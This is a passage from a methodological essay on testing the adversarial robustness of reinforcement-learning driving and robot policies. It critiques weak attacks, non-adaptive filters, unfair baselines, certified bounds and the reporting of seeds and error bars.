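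Its best training average was 28.1, almost exactly what the car that always slows down would earn under the default settings. This could be a coincidence. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön don't give their highway settings, and with a 30-second limit, as in the simulator's faster variant, 28.1 would be close to the maximum of 30. The SAC policy averaged 163.5 on the highway, so at least that policy must have used non-default settings.

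To test whether a policy is robust or merely insensitive to its observations, one can give it an observation from a different drive at each step and see whether its action changes. A robust policy should keep its action when an attacker slightly alters the observation, but often change it when the observation describes different traffic. If the action stays the same in both cases, the policy is insensitive. An even quicker check is to count how often the policy picks each of the five actions on clean observations, which would reveal a policy that always picks "slower".

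An insensitive policy is immune to observation attacks, so its score of 1.000 is correct. But it would also fail to react to a car braking in front of it, so a driving test in which such a policy does well is probably too easy.

### An 81% loss and a 3% loss

In the three-filter experiment, FGSM cut the DQN's highway return by 81%. In RoAd-RL, it lowered a highway DQN's score by 3%. Averaging over several attack budgets explains some of the difference, but not most of it. The largest budget, an ε of 0.05, has a weight of 25% in the RoAd-RL score, so a policy that lost 81% there and nothing at smaller budgets would have scored about 0.80. The actual score was 0.969, so even if the whole loss occurred at the largest budget, the DQN lost only about 12% of its return there.

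The papers do establish these differences:

| | Three-filter experiment | RoAd-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Attack size | one, not stated | five, from 0 to 0.05 |
| DQN training | 6,000 episodes | 4,087 episodes |
| Clean return | 30.63 in the test | 19.1 in the best 200 training episodes |
| Score | mean return at one attack size | area over five attack sizes, divided by the clean result |
| Episodes per condition | 100 | 600 |

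Both experiments used a DQN from the same software library and an observation of 25 numbers. The three-filter experiment may have used an ε well above 0.05, which would explain much of the difference between their results. The networks may also differ in how easily FGSM can change their actions. The papers don't say whether the experiments used the same time limits, rewards, traffic, observation scaling or FGSM loss function. RoAd-RL reports no collision rates for its highway policies, so we can't tell whether the attacked DQN crashed more often while keeping most of its return.

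The RoAd-RL paper cites the earlier experiment but doesn't discuss the difference between the two results. Testing both networks over the same range of budgets in the same highway settings would probably explain most of it. Without that test, neither result supports a general claim about how vulnerable DQN is on this highway.

### Fairness to rival defences

A new defence should be compared with the best version of each rival, but researchers have little incentive to do the work this takes. For example, the robust method DARRL crashed in 18.33% of drives without an attack in the CARRL study, but in only 1.50% in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, a study by an overlapping team that used the same left turn and traffic density. The training settings differ somewhat, for example in the batch size, and luck in training may also explain part of the gap. A much safer version of DARRL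 evidently exists, though there is no sign that the CARRL team deliberately weakened its rivals, since another method, TD3, crashed less in their study than in the other one.

One can partly allow for unequal driving skill by looking at what the attack adds. At the largest attack size in the CARRL study, the figures are:

| Method | Crashes, no attack | Crashes, ε = 0.07 | Added by the attack | Share of otherwise safe drives |
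|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC_Lag | 3.67% | 61.33% | 57.66 points | 60% |
| DARRL | 18.33% | 65.17% | 46.84 points | 57% |
| CARRL | 0.00% | 38.67% | 38.67 points | 39% |

The last column assumes that the attack never prevents a crash that would have happened anyway. SAC_Lag is closest to CARRL in raw collision rate, but DARRL is closest in crashes added by the attack. CARRL leads DARRL by 26.5 points in raw collision rate and by 8.2 points in added crashes. CARRL stays ahead on every measure, and by much more at the smaller attack sizes. Still, a comparison with a DARRL policy that drives well in clean traffic would be more convincing than any correction.

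The same problem affects tests with ordinary noise. *REINS* (2026) compares its trajectory planner with Plan-R1, the strongest baseline, on a simulated highway. With noise at 10% of each variable's standard deviation, REINS had a collision rate of 8.14% and Plan-R1 19.87%, a gap of 11.73 points. But the rates without noise were 5.67% and 12.83%, so 7.16 points of that gap existed before noise was added. Noise raised the collision rate by 44% for REINS and 55% for Plan-R1, so REINS is somewhat more robust, but by far less than the rates under noise alone suggest.

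Policies can't always be matched on clean performance, because some defences lower it by design. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, a hardened drone policy had a clean return of 553, compared with 1,137 for the ordinary one. The paper leaves out the attack results of policies with a clean return near zero and marks the gaps in its table. This is reasonable because an attack can't do much to a policy that already fails, but those cases should still count as failures of the defence. If a defence has an adjustable strength, researchers can compare it with others at settings that give the same clean return.

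Fair tuning means trying the same number of settings for every method and choosing among them using traffic excluded from the final test. The CARRL paper says that parameters were tuned carefully to keep the baselines competitive and were otherwise left at the software's defaults. It doesn't say how many settings were tried for each method, so readers can't judge whether CARRL was tuned more than the baselines.

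Retraining a baseline can make it look weaker than it is. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined KEEP, a reference policy in a benchmark for defending computer networks. When they ran its developers' trained network, it scored −191.34, close to the published −193.68. They then repaired faults in the released training code and retrained KEEP with three seeds. One run matched the released network, but the worst scored −316.72. A researcher who had trained KEEP only once and got that worst result could have reported a 125-point improvement for a new method that only matched the released network.

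It is safest to test the competing method's released network if one exists, and otherwise to check that the retrained version reaches the published clean score. Rice and colleagues examined five published comparison tables for this benchmark and found that none gave enough information, such as which version of a policy the researchers had tested, to make its numbers comparable.

### What the controls cost

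For retrained policies, a full set of controls can require substantial extra compute. The CARRL study compares seven methods and reports five training seeds for each, or 35 training runs. Adding one control with extra clean training and another with random noise would take ten more runs. If there is only enough compute for one control, training with random noise for the same number of steps is the better choice, because it controls for both the extra training and the disturbances.

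Controls for run-time filters need no retraining and take little compute. Mohan and colleagues could add eleven conditions to their highway experiment: the three filters and their average without an attack, the three pairs of filters under FGSM, random signs with and without the averaged filters, observations from other drives, and a car that always slows down. At 100 drives each, these would take 1,100 drives, less than a fifth of the 6,000 episodes that they used to train the DQN. highway-env also has a variant that runs 15 times faster, which would be enough for a first look.

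Software is not a major obstacle either. Mohan and colleagues' free RoAd-RL package runs a sweep of budgets and seeds with one command and includes PCA among its defences. Random noise is not a built-in attack, but users can add their own attacks. Even RoAd-RL's 115,200 test episodes needed only six trained policies. Reporting the clean results of its defences would add only a few rows to a table.

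## How strong the attack must be before a robustness score counts

Even a test with every useful control can overstate a defence if the attack is too weak to expose the policy's faults. Robustness within a budget ε means performance under the most damaging attack that ε permits, but the attacks researchers run may be weaker than that. The measured return is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case return, and the measured collision rate is a lower bound on the worst-case collision rate.

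A good score may come from a good policy or from a poor attack, so a bad score is more informative. In the left-turn experiment, PPO crashed in 82% of drives at the smallest attack size, and a better attack could only raise that figure. CARRL crashed in 3.67%, which may mean that it resists all such attacks or that this attack failed to find its weaknesses.

When researchers try several attacks on a policy, the lowest return they measure is their tightest upper limit on its worst-case return. Comparisons between policies are less reliable, because the difference between two upper limits does not limit the difference between the worst-case returns. If a defence raises the measured return from 6 to 18, the worst-case return could still be 3 both with and without it.

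A driving policy's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. In *Less is More* (2024), a PPO policy crashed in 10% of drives without an attack, 46% under a baseline attack called RA, and 96% under the paper's own method, with both attacks using FGSM. RA interfered about 26 times per drive, while the stronger method interfered only 2.5 times. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for highway-env's faster variant. Under PGD, a DQN and a PPO policy look equally robust, with mean returns of 15.7 and 15.2. Under a second attack, "WC Policy", the DQN's mean return falls to 3.7 and PPO's only to 13.6. The spread around the DQN's 3.7 is ±35, so the size of the gap between the two policies is very uncertain.

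### A gradient that bypassed the filters

In the three-filter experiment, Mohan and colleagues calculated the FGSM gradient for the policy without its filters, so a perturbation that does great harm to the unfiltered policy may do very little once the filters are applied.

In an invented example, an observation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in clean traffic. The policy stays in its lane as long as 3x₁ − 2x₂ is above zero. FGSM lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which lowers 3x₁ − 2x₂ by 5ε. A PCA filter fitted to clean traffic replaces both numbers with their average, so the two changes cancel and the attack has no effect. But an attacker who takes the filter into account can lower both numbers by ε, which lowers their average, and therefore the filtered value of 3x₁ − 2x₂, by ε.

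| Attack | Shift without the filter | Shift with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the policy alone | −5ε | 0 |
| Attack that allows for the filter | −ε | −ε |

The filter is useful because it cuts the largest possible shift from 5ε to ε, but the FGSM test makes its protection look complete. For the same reason, the 51% of lost return that the averaged filters restored on the highway may be too high. The size of any error can't be known without an adaptive attack, which is designed against the policy and the filters together. That test would have needed little computation here, because PCA is linear and the autoencoder is a very small network.

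The RoAd-RL software has the same gap by design. Mohan and colleagues give each attack access to the policy but not to the defence, so that users can combine any attack with any defence. The benchmark's good scores therefore apply only to attacks that ignore the defence. Its bad scores are more reliable, because the worst attack must do at least as much damage as the one tested. The SAC policy that lost about 85% of its highway score with the detector in place would lose at least that much against the worst attack.

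An attack's strength depends on its settings as well as its method. RoAd-RL's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10 by default. When the limit applies to each input separately, an input reaches the edge of its permitted range only if all ten steps push it the same way, and a single reversed step leaves it at 0.8ε. FGSM moves each input to the edge in one step, so PGD with these settings may be weaker than FGSM, the simpler method it is meant to improve on.

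Filters can also fail against attacks that don't target them. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a median filter and a diffusion-based filter on Pong. Both limited the damage from FGSM, but under the paper's own attack, scores with the median filter dropped to 2.97 for a DQN and 3.54 for A3C, on a scale from −21 to 21.

### The case for a fixed attack

A standard attack is still worth using because it gives a number that others can reproduce. Mohan and colleagues point out that most research groups write their own attacks and choose their own budgets, so readers can rarely compare two studies. Reinforcement learning has no shared test suite as widely used as those in image recognition, such as RobustBench.

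A fixed attack may also be realistic. An attacker who has obtained a driving network may not know that the manufacturer put a filter in front of it, and the right test is then an attack that uses the gradient through the policy alone. Ordinary sensor noise doesn't adapt to a defence either.

These reasons support narrower claims than robustness within ε, such as that one defence scores higher than another under FGSM at a stated ε, or that the filters help against an attacker who doesn't know about them. The second claim holds only while the filters stay secret, which is hard to assume once they are published.

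Using the same attack on every system also doesn't guarantee that it is equally strong against each. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained two image classifiers with the same architecture. One learned from labelled examples in the usual way (supervised learning), and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. These are their accuracies on attacked images:

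| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD-CE, a more adaptive gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Images made with the supervised classifier's gradients | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The attack settings differ between rows, so results can only be compared within a row. Under PGD, reinforcement learning seems to make the classifier eleven times as accurate, but the advantage almost vanishes under the other three attacks. Zou and colleagues found that the gradients of the classifier trained with reinforcement learning are small and keep changing direction, so successive PGD steps partly undo each other. PGD therefore misses damaging images that an attacker can easily find by training a supervised twin.

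It is unclear whether driving policies share this trait. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite in a DQN that plays Pong. With an ε of 0.005, PGD could make the DQN take a randomly chosen action in every trial, but could make a similar supervised classifier output a randomly chosen label in only 15% of trials. If PGD barely affects a policy, researchers should therefore check the result with an attack that doesn't use the policy's gradients.

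### Attackers that learn

FGSM and PGD attack each decision separately. An attacker that plans ahead may accept a harmless action now if it leads the car to a place where one wrong lane change causes a crash. In the state-adversarial model that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, finding such an attacker for a fixed driving policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with the negative of the driving policy's reward as the attacker's reward.

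In 2021 Zhang and others trained attackers this way, a method now known as SA-RL. The attacker has to choose a change for every input number, which makes learning very slow when the input is an image. In PA-AD, a method by Sun and colleagues, a learned component chooses the direction in which to push the policy's decision, and a gradient calculation finds the change to the observation that pushes it that way. On Pong, with a tiny ε of 0.0002, a DQN that normally scores 21 still scored 20 under SA-RL, but −10 under an attack based on FGSM and −21 under PA-AD.

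Sun and colleagues also re-tested a network that Oikarinen and colleagues had trained with RADIAL and released. Its average scores in RoadRunner over 50 episodes were:

| Attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,102 | 39,102 |
| Random noise | 41,584 | 23,766 |
| Push away from the preferred action | 41,824 | 9,808 |
| The same, with momentum | 42,330 | 35,598 |
| Push towards the action with the lowest value | 40,572 | 39,866 |
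| Change the action probabilities as much as possible | 42,014 | 18,994 |
| PA-AD | 38,214 | 1,366 |

Oikarinen and colleagues had reported scores above 10,000 at the larger budget, and the lowest score in the repeat with earlier attacks was close to that, at 9,808. PA-AD then reduced the score to 1,366. An attack based on a plausible idea can evidently still be weak. Pushing the network towards the action it valued least did not lower its score, while random noise reduced its score by 39%.

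At the smaller budget, the network lost almost nothing even under PA-AD, so RADIAL did protect it there. A second RADIAL network, trained with A3C, kept 29,768 of its 30,854 points at the larger budget. The re-test disproved one claim about one network and strengthened the evidence for the other claims.

A policy can also adapt to the attacker it trains with. ATLA alternates between training a policy and training an SA-RL attacker. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an ATLA policy received a reward of 3,765 under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD. When Sun and colleagues trained a policy against PA-AD instead, it received 3,694 under SA-RL and 2,986 under PA-AD. CARRL trained against an attacker that interferes rarely and did best in tests with such an attacker, so a test with a differently designed attacker would show how far its robustness extends.

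### 2,328 attackers for each policy

Learned attackers add another difficulty because their own training may fail. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers with 216 different settings against a simulated walking robot whose normal return is 4,472. Only one setting reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. A random sample of 30 settings would have had a 14% chance of including the successful one. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the settings pushed the return below 2,000, so a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 89% of the time.

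Andam and colleagues, in September 2026, took this problem more seriously than most. They compared eight training methods on three simulated robots and trained a separate set of 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot:

| Type of attacker | Number | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 |
| SA-RL | 600 | 275 |
| Robust SARSA (RS) | 432 | 172 |
| Total | 2,328 | 1,382 |

RS learns how valuable each action is to the policy and then pushes the policy towards poor ones. The published search grids imply 776 settings with three training seeds each, and every attacker played 1,000 episodes. By comparison, Andam and colleagues cite earlier studies with 30, 50 or 216 attackers. Their own evaluation took about 33,000 CPU-hours, or nearly four years on a single processor, not counting the tests they used to choose the policies.

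These are some of the results. SA is the penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Andam and colleagues' own RaC methods treat robustness as a constraint during training.

| Robot and method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d, Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
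| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah, Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| HalfCheetah, Radial + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 4,620 | 4,780 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |

Under attack, the SA policy's reward on Walker2d drops from 6,129 to 401, a loss of 93%. Radial loses less than 1% on HalfCheetah but 83% on Walker2d, so robustness on one task is weak evidence of robustness on another. No type of attacker is always the strongest. If Andam and colleagues had used only RS, which takes the least computation, RaC-Mono's result on Walker2d would have been about 1,000 points higher. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial would have scored slightly higher than Radial + SA, whereas under SA-RL it scores almost 900 points lower.

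Two choices make the scores more favourable than the number of attackers suggests. Andam and colleagues trained many policies with each method and discarded those that did badly against 40 RS attackers. They then ran the full test on the rest and reported the policy with the best result under attack. The table therefore shows what a developer can get by testing and selecting policies, which is likely to be better than the result of a typical training run. This makes the SA policy's score of 401 on Walker2d look even worse, since it was the best result among the policies that got the full test.

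They also report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the episodes. It is stable, but it leaves out the worst quarter. An attack that ruined one episode in five would hardly lower it, even though those episodes would matter most for a driving policy.

### Old sensor readings in CARLA

The attacks so far all add a small change to the current observation. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, studied an attacker who delays part of the observation instead. Their driving policies in CARLA receive a camera image and numbers for the speed and planned route, and output steering and throttle. The attacker can replace either the image or the numbers with those from ten steps earlier, which are genuine readings but no longer match the rest of the observation.

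A learned attacker, STA, decides when to do this and which input to delay. It can interfere at most 30 times in a drive of up to 50 steps, and it sees the policy's chosen actions but not its network. Xiong and Chang compared it with delays at random moments and with a learned attacker that uses PGD. Each collision rate for the first three policies comes from 50 drives with each of five seeds:

| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language policy |
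|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
| One input delayed at random moments | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Both inputs delayed at random moments | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 2% |
| PGD with learned timing | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% | 2% |
| STA | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 62% |

In the PPO column, random delays to one input didn't increase crashes, but the same kind of delay at well-chosen moments raised the crash rate from 6.8% to 35.6%, with 24 interventions per drive instead of 30. A study that tested only random delays would have found PPO quite safe.

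DARRL crashed more often under PGD than under STA, the opposite of PPO. SAC's crash rates under the two attacks are too close to tell apart with 250 drives each. Xiong and Chang conclude that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not imply robustness to the other. They are right, but DARRL is an odd example because it is meant to train a policy against disturbed observations, yet it did worse here than PPO and SAC under PGD. According to the paper, all these policies were trained on clean observations, so this version of DARRL may have lacked its main defence.

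The best evidence comes from the fourth policy, which uses a vision-language model. PGD left its collision rate at 2%, but STA raised it to 62%, so a test with PGD alone would have made the policy look extremely robust.

The table doesn't show which of the two kinds of attack is stronger, because Xiong and Chang don't state how large the PGD changes were, and a larger ε might have reversed the result for PPO. A delay has no obvious ε, and an image from ten steps ago may differ from the current one in almost every pixel, so it lies far outside the small range of changes that most defences are built for.

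Robustness is therefore relative to a threat. A robustness claim needs to specify which changes the attacker can make, how large they are, how often they can occur, and what the attacker knows. Without these details, it is unclear what it means to call one policy more robust than another, because PPO is more robust than DARRL to one of these attacks and less robust to the other.

### Equal effort and fresh episodes

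A fair comparison puts equal effort into attacking every defence. For learned attackers, this means training new ones against each defended policy, with the same attacker types, number of settings, training time and budget. Reusing the attackers that worked best on the undefended policy isn't enough, because they have learned to exploit that policy's weaknesses.

Putting more effort into attacking one policy than another can make equally robust policies look different. Suppose two defended policies would each crash in 40% of drives under any of the available attackers. A researcher tests one policy with 5 attackers and the other with 50, gives each attacker 100 drives, and reports the highest collision rate for each policy. By chance alone, the reported rate will average about 46% for the first policy and about 51% for the second.

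Both figures are also too high, because choosing the most successful attacker also selects for luck. Running the chosen attacker again in new traffic and reporting only the second result corrects this, and that result would average 40% for both policies. It is a fair estimate of a lower limit on the worst-case collision rate, whereas the result from the episodes used for selection may exceed the true worst case.

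Andam and colleagues don't mention retesting the strongest attacker on fresh episodes, but their 1,000 episodes per attacker keep the selection bias small. If all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, the lowest average would fall about 3.5 standard errors below the true average. For the SA policy on Walker2d, that is about 230 points, which is minor beside a loss of more than 5,700 but enough to make small differences meaningless. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, SA beat RaC-SA by 55 points, and selection could have shifted either result by more than that.

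Most research groups can't run thousands of attackers, but they can report how the lowest return changes as the number of attackers grows. If it is still falling at the end, the search was too short. A flat line suggests that the search was long enough but doesn't prove it. For the walking robot, most random samples of 30 settings would have produced a flat line at a misleadingly high return.

Equal computing time doesn't always mean equal strength. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a system that moves around before it identifies what it is looking at. Even with a memory-saving technique, the researchers could run an adaptive attack through the whole system on their graphics card for only 4 of the full 16 steps, so they also attacked the perception and movement networks separately. A complicated defence may look strong partly because testing it takes a lot of computing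 resources, and researchers should say where their attack had to stop.

### What certified bounds add and cost

An untried attack may succeed even if every attack tried so far has failed. Verification avoids this problem by calculating bounds that hold for every permitted attack, the same bounds used in the greedy worst-case return. If the preferred action's lowest possible value is above every other action's highest possible value, the decision is certified, meaning no attack within ε can change it.

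In the example with two numbers, the preference 3x₁ − 2x₂ can move by at most 5ε, so any preference above 5ε is safe without the filter. That calculation is exact because it has only one step. In a deep network, the simplest method tracks the range of each unit separately and ignores how the units depend on each other. If two units both equal x and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but the separate ranges allow anything from −2ε to 2ε. Over several layers, such errors can grow until almost no decision can be certified.

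If the policy always picks the action with the highest value and its first decision is certified, the car acts as it would have without an attack and reaches the same next true state. The same reasoning applies to each later decision, so if all 40 decisions in a drive are certified, the whole drive is unchanged. This condition is demanding, because even with 98% of decisions certified and the exceptions spread at random, only 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, of drives would be fully certified.

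A drive in which only some decisions are certified still gives a lower bound on return if rewards are never negative, as in highway-env by default. The bound is the total reward earned before the first uncertified decision. If the car earns 0.75 per step and the 21st decision is the first uncertified one, its return is at least 15 whatever the attacker does.

Attack results and certificates can agree quite well. In BankHeist, over 98% of the decisions made by Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN were certified at an ε of 1/255, and none of the attacks that Sun and colleagues tried noticeably lowered its score. In RoadRunner, where just over 47% were certified, PA-AD reduced the score from 46,440 to 38,652.

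There are also formulas that bound the return directly, but they can be too pessimistic to use. Andam and colleagues corrected the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound and replaced the largest change in the policy with the average change:

loss under the worst attack ≤ 2 · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D

Here the loss is in discounted return, R_max is the largest absolute reward per step, and γ is the discount factor. For a deterministic policy, D is the share of decisions that an attacker could change, with early decisions weighted more heavily. With an R_max of 1 and a γ of 0.99, the constant is 20,000, while the highest possible discounted return is 100. If D is 1%, the formula limits the loss to 200, twice the highest possible return. The bound is informative only when D is below about 0.5%.

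A certificate also covers only the threat it was defined for. Bounds for small changes within ±ε do not cover a camera image from ten steps ago. The bounds hold only for the observations that researchers have checked. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the usual term "certified defence" because their method gives no guarantee for new data. If a policy has run-time filters, the calculation must include them. Tight bounds usually require special training, which may lower the clean return.

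Even a loose certificate is useful alongside an attack result, because the attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case collision rate and the certificate gives an upper bound. Suppose the best attack causes a crash in 9% of test drives, and 45% of the drives are crash-free and fully certified. The worst-case collision rate across all the test drives is then between 9% and 55%. This range shows how much uncertainty the tests leave, and a better attack or a tighter certificate would narrow it.

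## Training seeds, evaluation seeds and what an error bar measures

An attack result or a certificate describes one trained network, and another training seed might have produced a network that crashes more or less often under the same attack. An error bar on a collision rate may therefore cover only part of the uncertainty, depending on whether the researchers repeated the training, the evaluation or both.

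### Four sources of variation

Chance enters a robustness test through the training of the policy, the training of the defence, the training of the attacker, and the test episodes. A run-time filter can have its own training. The autoencoder that Mohan and colleagues used learned from a sample of clean observations, and another sample would have given a slightly different filter. In adversarial training, a single run produces both the policy and its defence. What researchers need to repeat depends on their claim:

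| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This policy is safer with this filter under this attack | test episodes |
| This type of filter makes this policy safer | training of the filter, test episodes |
| This method produces safer policies | training of the policy, test episodes |
| This policy withstands attackers of this type | training of the attacker, test episodes |

The first claim is enough for a company about to release one network. A paper that proposes a training method needs the third, because its readers will train their own networks.

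Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, isolated the effect of policy training with a simulated drone that learns to hover. Five PPO runs with the same seed produced identical networks, each with a return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had a mean return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27. Every network flew the same 20 test episodes, so this spread came from training alone. The five identical runs show that the software is reproducible, but they provide only as much evidence about PPO as one run. A fixed seed guarantees the same result only if the simulator is deterministic. When Haridevan and colleagues controlled the drone through ROS 2, a common messaging system for robots, repeated trials from the same starting state diverged.

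Attackers can vary even more. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained attackers to steer a simulated robot to the wrong place by altering its actions. In the simpler of two tasks, only two of the five attackers that saw the robot's full state reached a high reward, compared with four of the five that saw only the robot's actions and the distance to the attacker's goal. If two in five is the typical success rate, a researcher who trains one full-state attacker has a 60% chance of getting a poor one, and may then call the robot robust. Averaging over several attackers doesn't solve this, because the failed ones make the robot look more robust. A worst-case claim should still be based on the strongest attacker.

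### The variance of a mean

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, treat each training run as one measurement. They average 100 test episodes into a single number for each run, and use only these numbers to compare methods. The reason becomes clear if one splits the result of episode j with the policy from run i into three parts:

xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ

Here μ is the method's long-run average, aᵢ is how far this policy lies from that average, and bᵢⱼ is the luck of one episode. Averaging over E episodes divides the variance of b by E but leaves aᵢ as it was, since all the episodes share it. Averaging over S independent runs then divides both variances by S:

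variance of the mean = σ²(runs) / S + σ²(episodes) / (S · E)

The square root of this variance is the standard error.

Suppose a method's policies crash in 20% of drives on average, and their true collision rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single drive either ends in a crash or doesn't, so its standard deviation is √(0.2 · 0.8) = 0.4, or 40 points. An estimate of the method's average collision rate from one training run and 100 drives has a standard error of √(10² + 40²/100), or 10.8 points. Ignoring the variation between policies would give 40/√100, or 4 points.

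| Training runs | Drives per run | Standard error from the drives alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 points | 10.8 points |
| 1 | 500 | 1.8 points | 10.2 points |
| 5 | 100 | 1.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 500 | 0.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 25 | 20 | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |

With five runs, increasing the number of drives per run from 100 to 500 barely reduces the standard error. Even with unlimited drives, it would stay at 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. Spreading a total of 500 drives over 25 runs instead of five lowers it from 4.8 to 2.7 points.

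A spread of ten points between runs is realistic. In the left-turn experiment of *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, the SAC policies had a standard deviation of 9.00 points without an attack, and most of it came from training. Under the weakest attack, the standard deviation for TD3 was 23.86 points.

Training runs are expensive, so 25 runs with 20 drives each is rarely the best use of a computer. For a fixed amount of computing, the best number of drives per run is

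E = σ(episodes) / σ(runs) · √(cost of a training run / cost of a test drive)

Mohan and colleagues trained their DQN for 6,000 episodes. If a training episode takes about as much computing time as a test drive, the example above gives 4 · √6,000, or about 310 test drives per run. Any further computing time is better used for another training run.

### Many drives with one policy

Many test drives with one trained network can reveal a lot about that network but little about others trained by the same method, because the drives all share whatever luck the network had in training. In the example, 500 drives from five training runs give an estimate of the method's performance that is only as precise as one from 73 drives that each use a separately trained policy.

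Ignoring the variation between policies trained with the same method makes false discoveries very common. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher trains five policies with each and tests every policy for 100 drives. Treating each method's 500 drives as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference, but the true standard error is 6.8. A test meant to give false positives in 5% of such comparisons would give them in nearly half.

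Pooling the episodes also hides how the policies differ. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) report results both by episode and by policy in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. In one of their tasks, an agent controls traffic lights, and a certain pattern of signals causes lasting congestion. They trained each method with 50 seeds and tested every policy in 50 episodes. One version of DQN triggered the congestion in 41.3% of the 2,500 final test episodes, but only 24% of its policies did so in most of their episodes, by a count smoothed over the last stages of training. A method whose policies all failed in about two episodes out of five would have the same pooled figure, but it would need a different remedy from one that fails badly in some runs and works in others.

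### What "seed" means in published experiments

Researchers use the word "seed" for several different kinds of repetition:

| Experiment | Policies per method | Test episodes per policy and condition | What the seed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues, three filters | 1 | 100 | nothing, since all seeds are fixed |
| Mohan and colleagues, RoAd-RL | 1 | 120 at each attack size | test episodes |
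| Xiong and Chang | apparently 1 | 250 | not stated |
| *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* | 5 stated | 500 stated | training |
| Haridevan and colleagues | 5 | 20 | training |
| Corazza and colleagues | 50 | 50 | training |

The three-filter experiment can support a claim about one DQN with its filters. RoAd-RL adds three evaluation seeds, but still has only one trained network for each algorithm and task. Its software calculates the seed of each episode as

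episode seed = (10,007 · s + ℓ) mod 2³¹

where s is the evaluation seed and ℓ is the episode's number. The attack, the defence and the attack size don't enter the formula. If the numbering restarts at each attack size, the 600 episodes for each combination therefore contain only 120 different starting situations, and the car meets each of them five times.

Xiong and Chang trained and froze each driving policy before training an attacker against it, then ran 50 drives with each of five "independent seeds". The results show how much attackers vary if these seeds changed the attacker's training, but describe only a single attacker if the seeds changed just the traffic. In either case, the results don't show how a second PPO policy would perform under attack.

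The CARRL study states that it trained every method with five seeds, which is the right design for a claim about a training method. But most of its average collision rates, and the figures after the ± sign, fit three runs of 200 drives each better than five. Without an attack, SAC_Lag has a collision rate of 3.67 ± 6.35%, exactly what three runs with rates of 0%, 0% and 11% would give. PPO's collision rate of 82.17 ± 0.29% under the weakest attack matches three runs with rates of 82%, 82% and 82.5%.

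### Four numbers that can follow a ± sign

Suppose five training runs give collision rates of 8%, 14%, 18%, 26% and 34%, with a mean of 20%. A researcher could describe their spread in four ways:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (S − 1)) | 10.2 points |
| Variance | standard deviation squared | 0.0104 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Standard error | standard deviation / √S | 4.6 points |
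| 95% confidence interval | mean ± 2.78 standard errors | 7.3% to 32.7% |

The standard deviation describes how much the policies differ from each other, and it doesn't systematically shrink with more runs. The standard error describes the uncertainty of their mean and shrinks as the number of runs grows. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, a factor that comes from the t-distribution. The same five policies could be reported as "20 ± 10.2" using the standard deviation or "20 ± 4.6" using the standard error, which makes them look more consistent.

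Xiong and Chang report the mean and the variance. Under their attack, PPO's collision rate is "35.6 ± 0.001". The mean is a percentage, but the variance must be on a scale from 0 to 1, because a single crash in 50 drives changes a run's rate by two percentage points. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.032, or about 3 percentage points. For the policy with a vision-language model, they report "62.00 ± 0.00". Any variance below 0.005 rounds to 0.00, so results could still differ between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to about 7 percentage points.

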